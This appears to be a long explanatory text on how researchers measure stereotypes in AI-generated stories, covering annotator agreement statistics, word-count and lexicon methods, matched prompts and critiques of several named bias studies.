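At least two people normally label the same stories independently. When they disagree, they can talk it over, ask a third person or take a majority vote. They should calculate their agreement from the original labels, because after a discussion they will agree on almost everything.

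### Why 92% agreement can be poor

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It is misleading when stereotypes are rare. If two annotators read 100 stories and each finds a stereotype in five of them, they agree on 90% of the stories even if they never flag the same one.

| | Second annotator: stereotype | Second annotator: none |
|---|---|---|
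| First annotator: stereotype | 1 | 4 |
| First annotator: none | 4 | 91 |

The two annotators agree on 92 of the 100 stories, but 91 of those are stories that neither flagged. Of the nine stories that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only one. Two people who each flagged five stories at random would agree about as often overall.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label:

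kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both annotators would say "stereotype" for 0.05 × 0.05 of the stories and "none" for 0.95 × 0.95, so they would agree on 0.905 of them. Their observed agreement is 0.92, which gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

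Krippendorff's alpha approaches the problem from the side of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha pools the labels of all annotators to estimate how often they would disagree by chance. Here 10 of the 200 labels are "stereotype", so two labels drawn at random would differ 9.5% of the time. The annotators differed 8% of the time, so alpha is again about 0.16. The two measures are usually close in simple cases like this. Alpha can also handle three or more annotators, missing labels, and ratings on a scale, where confusing 1 with 2 should count for less than confusing 1 with 4. Klaus Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

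Both measures depend heavily on how common the label is. If the same annotators had each found a stereotype in 50 stories and still disagreed about eight, kappa would be 0.84. Some statisticians consider this a defect, since equally careful annotators get a worse score on a rarer label. Publishing the four counts with the coefficient lets readers judge for themselves. Neither measure shows that the labels are correct, because two colleagues who share a theory can agree and both be wrong.

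### Half a million stories without an identity in the prompt

The Jamal story comes from one of the largest collections of its kind. The study first appeared as *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024). Between August and November 2023, Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 stories, 1,000 for each of 100 prompts from each of five models (ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2). The prompts asked for stories of up to 100 words about, for example, "an American student who excels in science class" or "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need". None specified race, gender or sexual orientation, and the title refers to leaving the models free to choose.

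The prompts covered fifty situations at school, at work and between partners, friends or siblings. Each situation had two versions. In the neutral one, nobody depends on anyone else. In the other, one character has power over another or has something to give them, as when a star student mentors a struggling one.

The prompts didn't specify the characters' identities, so the researchers had to infer them from the stories. They trained a version of ChatGPT 3.5 to extract each character's name and any gendered words, and checked it against 4,600 stories they had labelled by hand. It found 97% of the gendered references and 99% of the names. Before the extra training it found only 80% of the gendered references, partly because it had trouble distinguishing "they" for one nonbinary person from "they" for a group. Race was harder to infer, and the researchers estimated it from names using Florida's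 voter records. In those records, 72.3% of people called Maria identify as Hispanic or Latino, so each fictional Maria counted as 0.723 of a Latina character. This avoids assigning every name to a single race, though names in Florida may not carry the same associations as names elsewhere. Voter records have no separate category for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so for these groups the researchers used the nationalities of people with Wikipedia biographies.

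They then calculated two ratios. The representation ratio measures omission in the neutral stories:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the US population

White characters made up 71% to 84% of the total, depending on the model and the setting. Their median ratio ranged from 1.25 at school to 1.34 at work, while the medians for other racial groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. Nonbinary characters had a ratio of 0.10.

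The subordination ratio applies to the stories with unequal characters:

subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

Asian women had a ratio of 3.75 in the workplace stories, so their share of the clients, patients and new employees was almost four times their share of the people in charge. Their ratio in the school stories was 0.45, so they were more often the star student there. Asian men had a ratio of 7.70 at school. White women were more often in the dominant role at school (0.25), and white men were at work (0.69).

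In the 75,000 school stories, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times, or in nearly one in five stories, and the star who helps 364 times. John was the struggling student 3,005 times and the star 5,239 times. A general preference for the name Maria can't explain why she was so rarely the star.

Some of the published ratios are far larger. In Claude 2.0's stories, male Latino students were, by one measure, 1,309 times more likely to be struggling than to be stars. That figure is the median of ratios calculated only from names above a given racial likelihood, as the threshold is raised step by step. Few such names occur in dominant roles. Across all settings, Claude 2.0 wrote 1,380 subordinate characters called Juan and one dominant Juan. The direction of the effect is clear, but when a ratio depends on one or two stories, a couple more dominant Juans would reduce it drastically. The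 abstract of the later version says that models are "hundreds to thousands of times more likely to omit or subordinate" minority characters. The omission figures do not support this, since even the lowest median ratio, 0.04 for couples in which both partners are nonbinary, is a 25-fold shortfall.

The prompts may also have inflated the subordination results, because they call only the dominant character American. A request for "an American software developer who mentors a new employee" leaves the employee's nationality open, and the contrast could lead a model to make the employee a foreigner. PaLM 2 responded with a story about an American developer called John and "his new Indian employee, Priya". A rerun that called both characters American, or neither, would show how much of the pattern comes from this wording.

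### What two readers found in the stories

The counts show that Maria struggles, but not how the stories explain why. In one Claude 2.0 story, Maria has recently moved from Mexico and is failing Spanish, her native language, until John tutors her. A program would record a subordinate Latina and a dominant white boy. Only a reader is likely to notice that the plot makes Maria bad at her own language so that John can help her.

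Shieh and colleagues began with an open reading of stories about the most frequent strongly racialised names. Few stories mentioned Indigenous or queer people at all, so they searched for descriptors such as "Native American" and "transgender". From this reading they defined three stereotypes:

- The white saviour is a well-meaning white character who rescues people of colour, while they seem incapable of helping themselves. Sara's rescue of Jamal is an example.
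- The perpetual foreigner belongs to an ethnic minority and remains an outsider in American society. ChatGPT 4's Ahmed, a "cantankerous" student from Cairo, grapples with the language until Charlie helps him.
- The noble savage is an Indigenous person who is simple, pure and close to nature. ChatGPT 4's Dale sits under an ancient oak and teaches a New Yorker to make dreamcatchers.

Two of the authors then coded 24 stories, three from each of eight identity categories, and initially agreed on 75%. Most of the disagreements arose because their scheme did not allow for stories with several stereotypes. Many of the stories about Native Americans, for example, had both a white saviour and a noble savage, so two coders who noticed both could still record different ones. The authors changed the scheme to allow overlaps and reached consensus. Having coders answer a separate yes-or-no question about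 each stereotype can avoid this problem, and it also lets researchers measure agreement on each one.

If the 75% refers to whole stories, the coders agreed on 18 out of 24, and with so few stories the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. The paper doesn't report kappa, which also depends on how often the coders used each label. Kappa would be about 0.63 if both coders used three labels equally often, but about 0.48 if both used one label for 70% of the stories and split the rest evenly between three others. The later consensus doesn't independently confirm the labels, because it covered the same 24 stories and followed a discussion. The coders were also authors who knew the wider dataset and could see the names.

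The coding also lacked a comparison group. Its eight categories consisted of Latino, Middle Eastern, Asian, Black, Indigenous and queer characters. A white Sarah was the struggling student in 5,939 of the school stories, but the coders did not check whether she was as passive and grateful as Maria. Many prompts specified a rescue, so Sarah may well have been grateful too. The model's contribution was to choose who needed rescuing, and the name counts are better evidence of that than the 24 coded stories.

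Some findings from the reading come with totals. "Inuit" appeared in 13 of the 500,000 stories, and in 12 of them the Inuit character was a sick patient. "Native American" appeared in 109, of which 68 mentioned Native Americans only as a history topic in class. Of the 19 in which a Native American had the dominant role, 18 were about teaching an old craft or similar hobby. Reading also prompted a new count, after one story featured a nonbinary photographer called Alex who lives off a partner's salary. Alex depended on the partner in all 32 stories about money with a nonbinary Alex. The woman depended on the man in 66% of the 14,282 comparable stories about a man and a woman with unequal finances. Patterns noticed in close reading should be checked this way, because a count of all the relevant stories includes any that don't fit.

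### Letting a program choose the stories

No one can read half a million stories closely, and people who pick a sample by hand tend to pick striking stories. Shieh and colleagues guarded against this by clustering stories that shared stereotypes and taking their printed examples from the largest cluster for each group. In *We Don’t Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) instead selected texts using a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same texts. They gave the model gendered seed words for three topics (feminine, masculine and nonbinary) and used it to find other words associated with each. They then read the 25 texts that scored highest on each topic.

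The readers answered four fixed questions about every text: which objects, places and activities appear, how it describes people and bodies, which narratives recur, and which stereotypes it uses. With fixed questions, a reader has to take notes on the dull stories as well as the vivid ones. The English texts came from Llama 2. The prompts named an identity, such as "a trans woman" or "a Muslim man", unlike those of Shieh and colleagues. Llama refused about half of the prompts, which left 3,239 texts to choose from.

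The close reading found that women in the stories were often anxious, but for different reasons. Those not described as trans worried about things like a presentation at work, while trans women worried about harassment and whether others would accept them. Few people would have thought to count this difference. The stories also dwelt on the looks of trans women, but seldom on those of other women.

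The 75 texts were selected because they scored as the most gendered, so they cannot represent all 3,239. The selection was also unstable. Most of the masculine texts were about weddings and parties, but two of three further topic models trained on the same stories linked men to travel instead. The topic modelling seems to have grouped some texts by the situation in the prompt rather than by gender. Devinney and colleagues accept that some of their English findings may therefore be spurious, and suggest repeating the reading with other topic models.

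Their Swedish experiment is the best evidence for reading the stories. They asked a Swedish model, GPT-SW3, for 900 stories each about Black, white and Arab characters, then listed the words most exclusive to each group. "Terrorist" appeared in four stories about Arabs. A word count would have recorded a link between Arabs and terrorism, but in all four stories another character uses the word as a slur against the protagonist. The researchers then searched for the Swedish words for "hit", "pistol", "knife" and "weapon" and found similar numbers of violent stories for the three groups, so a count would have shown little difference. They read these stories to see who attacked whom. The opponent was explicitly Black in 64% of the violent stories about white people, and explicitly white in 37% of those about Black people.

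### A reading without a codebook

*He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), published in June 2026 by the South African news site Daily Maverick, reported that stories by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot gave men plans and futures and gave women emotions and relationships. The article mentions 112 story prompts, but according to *Insidious by Design* (2026), the study behind it, 96 asked for stories and the other 16 were questions about economic development. Each of the four chatbots wrote one story for every combination of twelve names and two opening lines.

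*Insidious by Design* describes what its authors looked for, including the characters' circumstances and which characters have plans rather than feelings. It has no codebook, no agreement figures and no count of the stories that fit each pattern. Instead of counts, it reports that fathers are stoic in "nearly all" the stories and that the fathers of Black male characters are "frequently" absent.

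Some of the comparisons also seem to pair stories written from different prompts. One prompt has the character getting out of bed, and the other has the character collecting a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification. The paper contrasts ChatGPT's Mthokozisi, who straightens his sheets and whispers encouragement to himself, with its Schalk, who plans a family celebration, a call to thank his teachers and his first year of engineering. Mthokozisi's story reads like a continuation of the first prompt, and Schalk's like a continuation of the second. Anyone who has just passed their final exams has a reason to make plans, so the difference may come from the prompt and not the name. The same problem affects the contrast between Grok's Nompilo, who listens to a rooster and thinks about a former lover, and its Schalk, who has won a bursary. Those two characters also differ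 in race and gender. The authors classed only three of the twelve names as plainly female.

The study is still useful because it establishes that popular chatbots wrote these passages, and because the researchers recognised history in them that a foreign reader might miss, such as the apartheid-era townships behind the settings given to Black characters. They also noticed that information about the user can change a chatbot's story. ChatGPT gave a heroine called Sioux McKenna an apartment overlooking Central Park, but when the real McKenna logged in, the heroine became a researcher in Makhanda. The researchers describe their results as suggestive, though they also write, less cautiously, of a "striking pattern". Their reading supports a hypothesis about men, women and plans, but it cannot show how often the pattern occurs or that the names cause it.

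With only 96 stories, a proper test would have taken little work. Two people could have read every story with the names hidden, recorded whether each protagonist makes a plan beyond that day, and compared the results among stories with the same opening line. A published table of the results would have included the women with plans and the men without them, whom selected quotations can easily leave out.

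### Who does the labelling

Devinney and colleagues assigned the English texts by gender, so a nonbinary author read the nonbinary texts, a woman the feminine ones and a man the masculine ones. They argued that people with the relevant experience would probably catch patterns that others overlook. This is plausible, but their design can't test it, because no two readers read the same English texts.

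Studies of offensive language have found that ratings vary with annotators' beliefs and identities. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked Americans with varied politics to rate the toxicity of online posts. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) compared raters who identified as African American, as LGBTQ or as neither, and found that a rater's identity affected ratings of comments about those groups. Both studies measured toxicity in short texts, so the effects could be larger or smaller for stereotypes in stories.

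Annotators cannot recognise a stereotype they have never encountered. Shieh and colleagues read Priya, a grateful character who is always the one being mentored, as an instance of the American stereotype of Asian women as obedient followers. An annotator in a country without that stereotype might see only a polite new employee. Both could be right about their own societies, so researchers should state in the codebook whose stereotypes it covers.

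Many projects reduce several opinions to one number. *Bias in AI systems* describes a benchmark in which five American crowd workers rate each response on a four-point scale and the researchers average the ratings into a bias score. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4 have the same average, 2.2, as ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The first set suggests that three people found the text harmless and two found it seriously stereotyped, whereas the second suggests that the text is mildly questionable. If the two people who gave a 4 are the only raters from the group the text portrays, the average hides the most useful information in the ratings.

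Whether to average depends on why the annotators differ. If one of them misread the story, a majority vote removes the mistake. If the instructions were unclear, as with the overlapping stereotypes, the researchers should fix the codebook and label the stories again. If the annotators understood both the story and the instructions and still differ, averaging their labels discards information. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained a classifier to predict each annotator's label separately. Across seven tasks, it did as well as or better than a classifier trained on the majority label. Researchers who need a single figure can still calculate one, provided they also publish the individual labels and what they know about the annotators.

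## Matched prompts and word counts

The stories about Daniel and Maria at the hospital came from matched prompts, which are identical except for one identity cue, in this case the name. Suppose a model answers each prompt a thousand times, and Maria comforts a patient in 600 of her stories while Daniel does so in 300 of his. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and only the name differed between the prompts, so the name must have caused it. The evidence is much weaker without this control, which McKenna and Tshuma's comparison of Schalk with Mthokozisi seems to lack.

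A researcher keeps the model version, its settings and all wording except the cue fixed, and repeats each request many times. The name Maria can suggest both gender and ethnicity, so a difference between the responses for Maria and Daniel could come from either. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) avoids this by stating the user's identity outright, in sentences such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Two ages, two genders and two origins give eight versions of every prompt, so the researchers can compare men with women of the same age and origin. However, few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and a model may react to the odd phrasing.

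The researcher then has thousands of stories to compare, and the cheapest way to do it is to count words.

### Words that set a group apart

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) is an early example. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 2,700 personas, or descriptions of an imagined person, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered fifteen groups, combining five ethnicities with three genders.

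The title refers to markedness, an idea from linguistics. English speakers tend to mention a person's race or gender when it departs from an assumed default, as in "a female surgeon". Cheng and colleagues treated white people and men as the defaults and looked for words that were significantly more common in texts about everyone else. The list for Asian women includes only words that were significantly more common in texts about them than in either the texts about white people or the texts about men.

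Finding such words is harder than it sounds. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, demonstrated the problem with speeches about abortion by Democratic and Republican politicians. When they ranked words by the difference in frequency, "to" and "the" came near the top, because very common words fluctuate by large amounts. Ratios favoured rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, while for variants of "baby" they were only 5.4 times. Their solution was to calculate a ratio and divide it by its own uncertainty:

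z = (log-odds of the word in group A − log-odds in group B) / √(1/count in A + 1/count in B)

The odds of a word are its occurrences divided by the occurrences of all other words. The example below applies the formula to three words in two invented sets of stories, each 10,000 words long.

| Word | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 520 | 480 | 40 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
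| resilient | 30 | 10 | 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| lighthouse | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

"The" has the largest difference, and "lighthouse" has the same ratio as "resilient", but only "resilient" has a score that passes the usual threshold of 1.96. The full method also adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both counts, in proportion to how common the word is in a wider set of texts. This pulls the scores of rare words towards zero.

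If a researcher tests 2,000 words whose true frequency doesn't differ between two groups, about fifty will still pass the threshold as typical of group A by chance. The formula also treats every occurrence of a word as separate evidence, so one story that uses "karate" fifteen times counts as much as fifteen stories that use it once each. Counting the stories that contain the word, instead of its occurrences, would solve this second problem.

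Most of the words Cheng and colleagues found are neutral or flattering. "Petite" and "delicate" were distinctive of Asian women, "vibrant" and "curvaceous" were distinctive of Latinas, and "strength" and "resilience" were distinctive of Black women. None of the leading words is negative according to a standard sentiment dictionary, so a search for insults would have missed the pattern. Some of the words contradict a stereotype. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was distinctive only of women. Cheng and colleagues argue that this can still reinforce the stereotype, because people tend to remark on independence only where they don't expect it.

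Cheng and colleagues also asked for thirty stories about each of the fifteen groups. "Martial arts" distinguished the stories about Asian characters. Words such as "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" distinguished stories about other marked groups, especially women of colour. Apart from explicit labels, the only distinctive words for the default groups were neutral ones like "town" and "shop". The researchers call the language of hard work and strength a myth of resilience, which presents hardship as normal and enduring it as admirable. The sample is small, though, with 90 stories about Asian characters, so a few about a karate champion might have been enough to put "martial arts" on the list.

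A method that draws its words from the generated text has an advantage over a fixed list of stereotypes. When Cheng and colleagues counted words from a published list of stereotypes about Black people, GPT-3.5's white personas contained more of them than its Black personas. The list included "tall" and "athletic", which GPT-3.5 also used freely for white people, and omitted words about resilience.

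The choice of statistic still matters. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) compares fifty texts for each of seven groups and ranks words by a plain ratio. The top words include "dragon" for men in GPT-3.5's texts and "coffee" for heterosexual people in Gemini's. These may well come from one or two stories, as Monroe and colleagues' argument would predict. The passages the paper quotes are better evidence. Their nonbinary, bisexual and lesbian characters often face rejection and discrimination, even when the prompt mentions no hardship.

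A word list also leaves out what happens in the story. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) applied the z-score to children's stories by a small Qwen model and found "forest" and "river" in stories about boys, and "kitchen" and "garden" in stories about girls. But a heroine in the kitchen may be cooking or putting out a fire, and to tell the difference, a program has to work out who does what to whom.

### Who acts and who holds power

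One approach is to score verbs. In 2017, Maarten Sap and others published a lexicon of verbs that crowd workers had rated for power and agency. Power concerns which of two people has the upper hand, and agency concerns whether the subject acts decisively. In "the man traps Irene", the man gets +1 for power and Irene gets −1. Someone who "obeys" has low agency. A subject can also have agency without power. For example, a person who "amuses" a king shows agency, but the lexicon assigns the power to the king.

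Antoniak, Field and colleagues (2023) released *RIVETER*, software that applies the lexicon to whole texts. It links pronouns to characters, finds the subject and object of each verb, and averages each character's scores. To test it, they had GPT-3.5 write 85 stories about pairs with unequal power, such as a doctor and a patient. The more powerful roles averaged 0.27 and the less powerful ones 0.04, so the program can detect an obvious difference.

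Power scores are less dependable on single texts. In one of the stories, Paul interviews Emily for a job, and she scores 0.25 to his 0.07, partly because he "thanked" her and "wished" her luck, verbs that the lexicon counts as giving power to the other person. Antoniak and colleagues take this as a sign that the program detected Emily's strength. It could equally reflect Paul's politeness, since he is the one who decides whether to hire her. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet gets one of the lowest power scores, though few readers would call her powerless.

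Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, measured power in another way. They collected the adjectives and verbs attached to each main character. They then represented words as vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, and subtracted the average vector of 141 words for weakness, submission and fear from the average of 113 words for strength and dominance. The result is a direction that runs from weak to strong:

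power score of a word = cos(word's vector, average strong vector − average weak vector)

A word that points in the strong direction scores close to 1, and one that points the opposite way scores close to −1. This method can score words on neither list, and it scores the main character separately from everyone else in the story.

Lucy and Bamman prompted GPT-3 with sentences from modern novels that each named a main character but contained no gendered pronoun. GPT-3 continued each sentence five times. When it wrote "he" in one continuation and "she" in another, they paired the two stories, which gave them a matched set of 7,334. Feminine characters in this set had lower power scores than masculine ones, and more of the words attached to them concerned appearance. Intellect scores did not differ significantly. Using a powerful verb in the prompt did not help much, since characters who were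 not masculine still had lower power scores, on average, than masculine characters in general.

Across all the stories, family took up 1.4 percentage points more of the text when the main character was feminine. In the matched stories the gap was 0.7 points, so about half of the original gap had come from differences between the prompts. But the matching was looser than in the hospital example, because the character's gender was part of what GPT-3 generated. It may have generated a plot about war first and the word "he" afterwards. The matched stories therefore show that gender and plot are linked, but not that the gender came first.

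### Abstract wording

Psychologists have found a subtler sign of stereotyping. People tend to describe behaviour they expect in abstract terms and behaviour that surprises them in concrete ones. Someone who believes that Germans are punctual might say that Karl "is punctual" when he arrives on time, but that he "missed the 8.15" when he doesn't. The abstract wording presents punctuality as part of Karl's character, while the concrete wording presents his lateness as a single event.

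Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, looked for this habit in short texts by six open models. Their prompts paired a group with a stereotypical trait (a German who is always on time), its opposite (a German who is not always on time) or a random trait (a German who hates mice). They measured how concrete and specific the words were and how often the texts used negation. If models share the human habit, the texts about stereotypical traits should be the most abstract.

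The models' language was about equally abstract for stereotypical traits, their opposites and random traits. On a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters averaged 3.00 for stereotypical traits, 3.03 for their opposites and 3.04 for random ones. Telling the models to write as a conservative, a baby boomer or one of nine other personas changed little.

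Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts are abstract enough to convey a stereotype. This is hard to accept, since there is no stereotype about Germans and mice. The results fit just as well with abstraction, measured this way, failing to detect stereotyping in generated text. The models did write more abstractly than people on Reddit, whose comments averaged 3.35, but those comments were people's remarks about themselves, often a sentence or two long, so the gap may reflect the type of writing. Averaging over every noun, verb and adjective could also hide a difference in the few words that describe the person, so a fairer test would score only those words.

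### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, combined matched prompts with word counts on a large scale. In their prompts, a narrator such as a mother, an uncle or a family doctor asks for a bedtime story for a child, and mentions the country the family comes from. Nothing in the prompt describes the child's interests. With 16 models, 35 countries, 12 narrators, two genders and five stories per combination, they planned

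16 × 35 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 67,200 stories.

Removing refusals and failures left 62,873 texts, of which 62,711 had a counterpart for the other gender with the same model, country and narrator. The paper says the prompts refer to a daughter or a son, but its printed template reads "my [CHILD-GENDER] child". If the models saw "my female child", the phrase may have drawn more attention to gender than "my daughter" would have.

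The main comparison uses two published dictionaries. One lists words for agency, meaning the pursuit of goals and self-assertion, and the other lists words for communion, meaning warmth and connection with other people. Agency words made up 32.14 of every 1,000 words in stories for daughters and 34.88 in stories for sons. The researchers compare such rates with a log-rate ratio:

log-rate ratio = ln(rate for sons / rate for daughters) = ln(34.88 / 32.14) = ln(1.085) ≈ 0.082

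A value of zero means no difference, and a positive value means the words are more common in stories for sons. Logarithms make the scale symmetrical, so doubling a rate gives +0.69 and halving it gives −0.69. The result of 0.082 corresponds to a ratio of e^0.082, or about 1.085, which is a rate about 8.5% higher.

Pooled rates like these can mislead if the stories for sons and the stories for daughters come from different mixes of models, countries and narrators. In stories for daughters, Gemma 3 12B used agency words almost three times as often as GPT-OSS 20B. If more of Gemma's stories had failed for daughters than for sons, the pooled stories for sons would have had a higher rate of agency words even if no model treated boys and girls differently. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that compares sons with daughters only within the same combination of language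 model, country and narrator. After this adjustment, stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words than stories for daughters, almost the same as the unadjusted differences.

To test whether chance could explain these differences, they shuffled the labels "son" and "daughter" among the stories within each combination 2,000 times. The shuffled stories very rarely produced gaps as large as the real one, though they would have done so often if the labels made no difference.

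When the researchers pooled the models, stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words for all 35 countries and all 12 narrators. The difference in agency words ranged from 0.4% for families from the Philippines to about 16% for families from Iran. The narrator's gender made little difference to the agency or communion results. It mattered more for words about sociability, such as friendliness, which were less common in stories for sons under every narrator, especially when a father told the story.

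A combined score, the log-rate ratio for agency minus the one for communion, was positive for all fifteen models with enough valid stories, but for different reasons. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters but fewer communion words for sons, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about as many communion words. GPT-4.1's combined score also varied across five separate runs (0.11, 0.02, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10), so a researcher with only one run might have found either a clear difference or almost none.

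The absolute differences are small. The published totals work out to about 6.0 agency words in an average story for a daughter and 6.5 in one for a son, a difference no parent would notice. But the average doesn't show how the extra words are distributed. Every son might get a very slightly more assertive story, or one son in ten might get a story with five more agency words, which would matter more to the families affected.

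The largest percentage difference is the least reliable. Career words were 112% more common in stories for sons, but they appeared only 320 times in the whole collection, and three models never used them. The list has just eight words, including "salary" and "corporation", which rarely appear in bedtime stories. The count would miss a story about a fisherman or an astronaut.

Muthukumarana and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. A simple classifier could identify the child's gender from this activity with more than 99% accuracy. But when they swapped the activity between prompts for sons and prompts for daughters, the effect on agency and communion words was not detectably different from that of random changes. Detecting a child's gender in a model's internal activity is therefore no substitute for measuring the stories it generates.

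### What readers made of the same stories

To check whether the word counts matched what people noticed, the researchers had three annotators read 50 pairs of stories, each with one story for a daughter and one for a son. The annotators rated which story put more emphasis on each of five qualities, on a scale from −2 to +2. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.76 and 0.80 for the four qualities that came up often. The researchers then calculated a rank correlation between these ratings and the differences in word counts.

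| Quality | Word count in stories for sons | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|---|
| Communion | −6.7% | 0.672 |
| Agency | +8.5% | 0.249 |
| Family | −3.7% | 0.120 |
| Ability | +13.0% | 0.044 |
| Career | +112.4% | Too few words to calculate |

Only the communion count correlated well with the readers' judgements. The ability count barely predicted which story had the more capable characters, although it showed one of the larger differences between sons and daughters. With only 50 pairs, these correlations are imprecise, and the true figure for agency could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5. The readers were also a narrow group, all native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with a background in engineering. But they agreed with one another enough that careless reading is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

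A likelier one is that the dictionaries count words across the whole story, whichever character they describe. Consider two invented openings.

> The strong king ordered his bravest knights to win back the castle. Lila waited by the window until they came home.

> Lila climbed down the well, tied the rope around the calf and pulled until it was free.

An agency dictionary would probably score the first opening higher because of words like "strong" and "win", even though Lila does nothing in it. In the second, she solves a problem by herself, but it is described in plain words that the dictionary may not contain. The actual results may have a similar problem. Words for low morality were 19% more common in stories for sons, which might mean that the boys in them behave worse, or just that the stories have more villains.

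Communion may be easier to count because a story about kindness is likely to use the word "kind", whereas writers often show ability through events. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) tried to capture what events imply by using a second model to infer the protagonist's unstated attributes, then comparing those attributes with word lists. That model might infer from the rescue of the calf that Lila is brave. But if it has stereotypes of its own, it could draw different conclusions about a boy who did the same.

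The experiment shows that models change their vocabulary with the child's gender, but not that sons hear about more capable heroes. Muthukumarana and colleagues interpret their counts only as differences in language. They also don't claim that the models exaggerate the differences found in human-written stories, which they did not measure. Researchers could test more directly whether sons hear about more capable heroes by comparing readers' average ratings of stories for sons and stories for daughters on a larger sample.

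### Putting the trait in the prompt

A researcher can also reverse the experiment by putting a trait in the prompt, leaving the identity open and seeing which gender the model chooses. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, using five models and 25 traits, such as "caring" and "aggressive". Psychological research links most of these traits to women or to men. Their dataset, StereoBias-Stories, has 148,082 children's stories, written from prompts with zero, one, two or six traits.

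If 70% of a model's heroes are male anyway, a 70% male share among its brave heroes doesn't link bravery to men. Masoudian and colleagues therefore compared the stories for each trait with stories whose prompts had no trait.

They measured gender with a list of 14,255 names and other gendered words:

gap = male share of gendered words − female share of gendered words

For GPT-4o, the gap without any trait was 0.432, so about 72% of the gendered words were male. A trait associated with women lowered the gap by 0.206 on average, and one associated with men raised it by 0.097. Three of the other models followed the same pattern. The smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters, was the exception, and it had also written the poorest stories. For 19 of the 24 traits and endings with a gender association, most of the models moved in the direction the psychological research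 would predict.

The sizes of these shifts are less certain than their direction, because some published figures conflict. For the largest DeepSeek model, the shifts imply an average gap of 0.161 with feminine traits and 0.530 with masculine ones, yet the published average for all its single-trait stories is 0.150, lower than both. Only four of the 28 traits and endings were gender-neutral, too few to explain the discrepancy if all 28 appeared about equally often.

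In this study, "bias" also refers to both the gap between the numbers of men and women and the link between gender and trait. Masoudian and colleagues describe feminine traits as mitigating bias, since they bring the stories closer to an equal split. But if a prompt about gossip makes a model write about women, it increases both the number of women and the strength of the stereotype. The gap score can therefore be low even when gender and trait are strongly linked.

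Like the dictionaries for bedtime stories, the measure covers everyone in the story, so a tale about a gossiping boy and his three sisters could count as mostly female. Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge that their counts can't be used to identify the aggressor in a story about aggression. The models may also have been responding partly to the pleasantness of the traits, since even masculine traits moved the stories slightly towards women when all the traits in a prompt were positive.

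### When a difference is personalisation

Some differences between stories generated from matched prompts are acceptable. A parent who mentions that the family comes from Ghana may want a story set in Accra, and the parent of a girl may well want a heroine. Muthukumarana and colleagues propose the principle that when a prompt leaves a child's interests open, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities and roles that the stories offer. Giving a daughter a heroine is compatible with this principle, but making heroines regularly kinder and less assertive than heroes violates it.

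The experiment can't separate the effect of the listener's gender from that of the hero's gender, because it specified only the listener's. Models may have given sons more male heroes and then written about male heroes differently. Researchers could separate the two effects by also specifying the hero's gender, so that some daughters get a story about a boy and some sons get one about a girl.

If more boys than girls enjoy stories about dragons, a model that knows only a child's gender will please more families by acting on that difference, but it will fail the girls who love dragons. A widely used model will make the same wrong guess for all of them. The model could instead offer both kinds of story or ask what the child likes. Researchers could test how much such guessing explains the differences between the stories by adding "who loves dragons" to both prompts. If the differences remained,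 the models would not merely be filling in a missing preference.

Reversing a stereotype is also different from treating groups equally. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women in some male-dominated occupations as well as some female-dominated ones. A score that measures only agreement with stereotypes would count the overrepresentation in male-dominated occupations as progress, while a matched test would record it as another difference.

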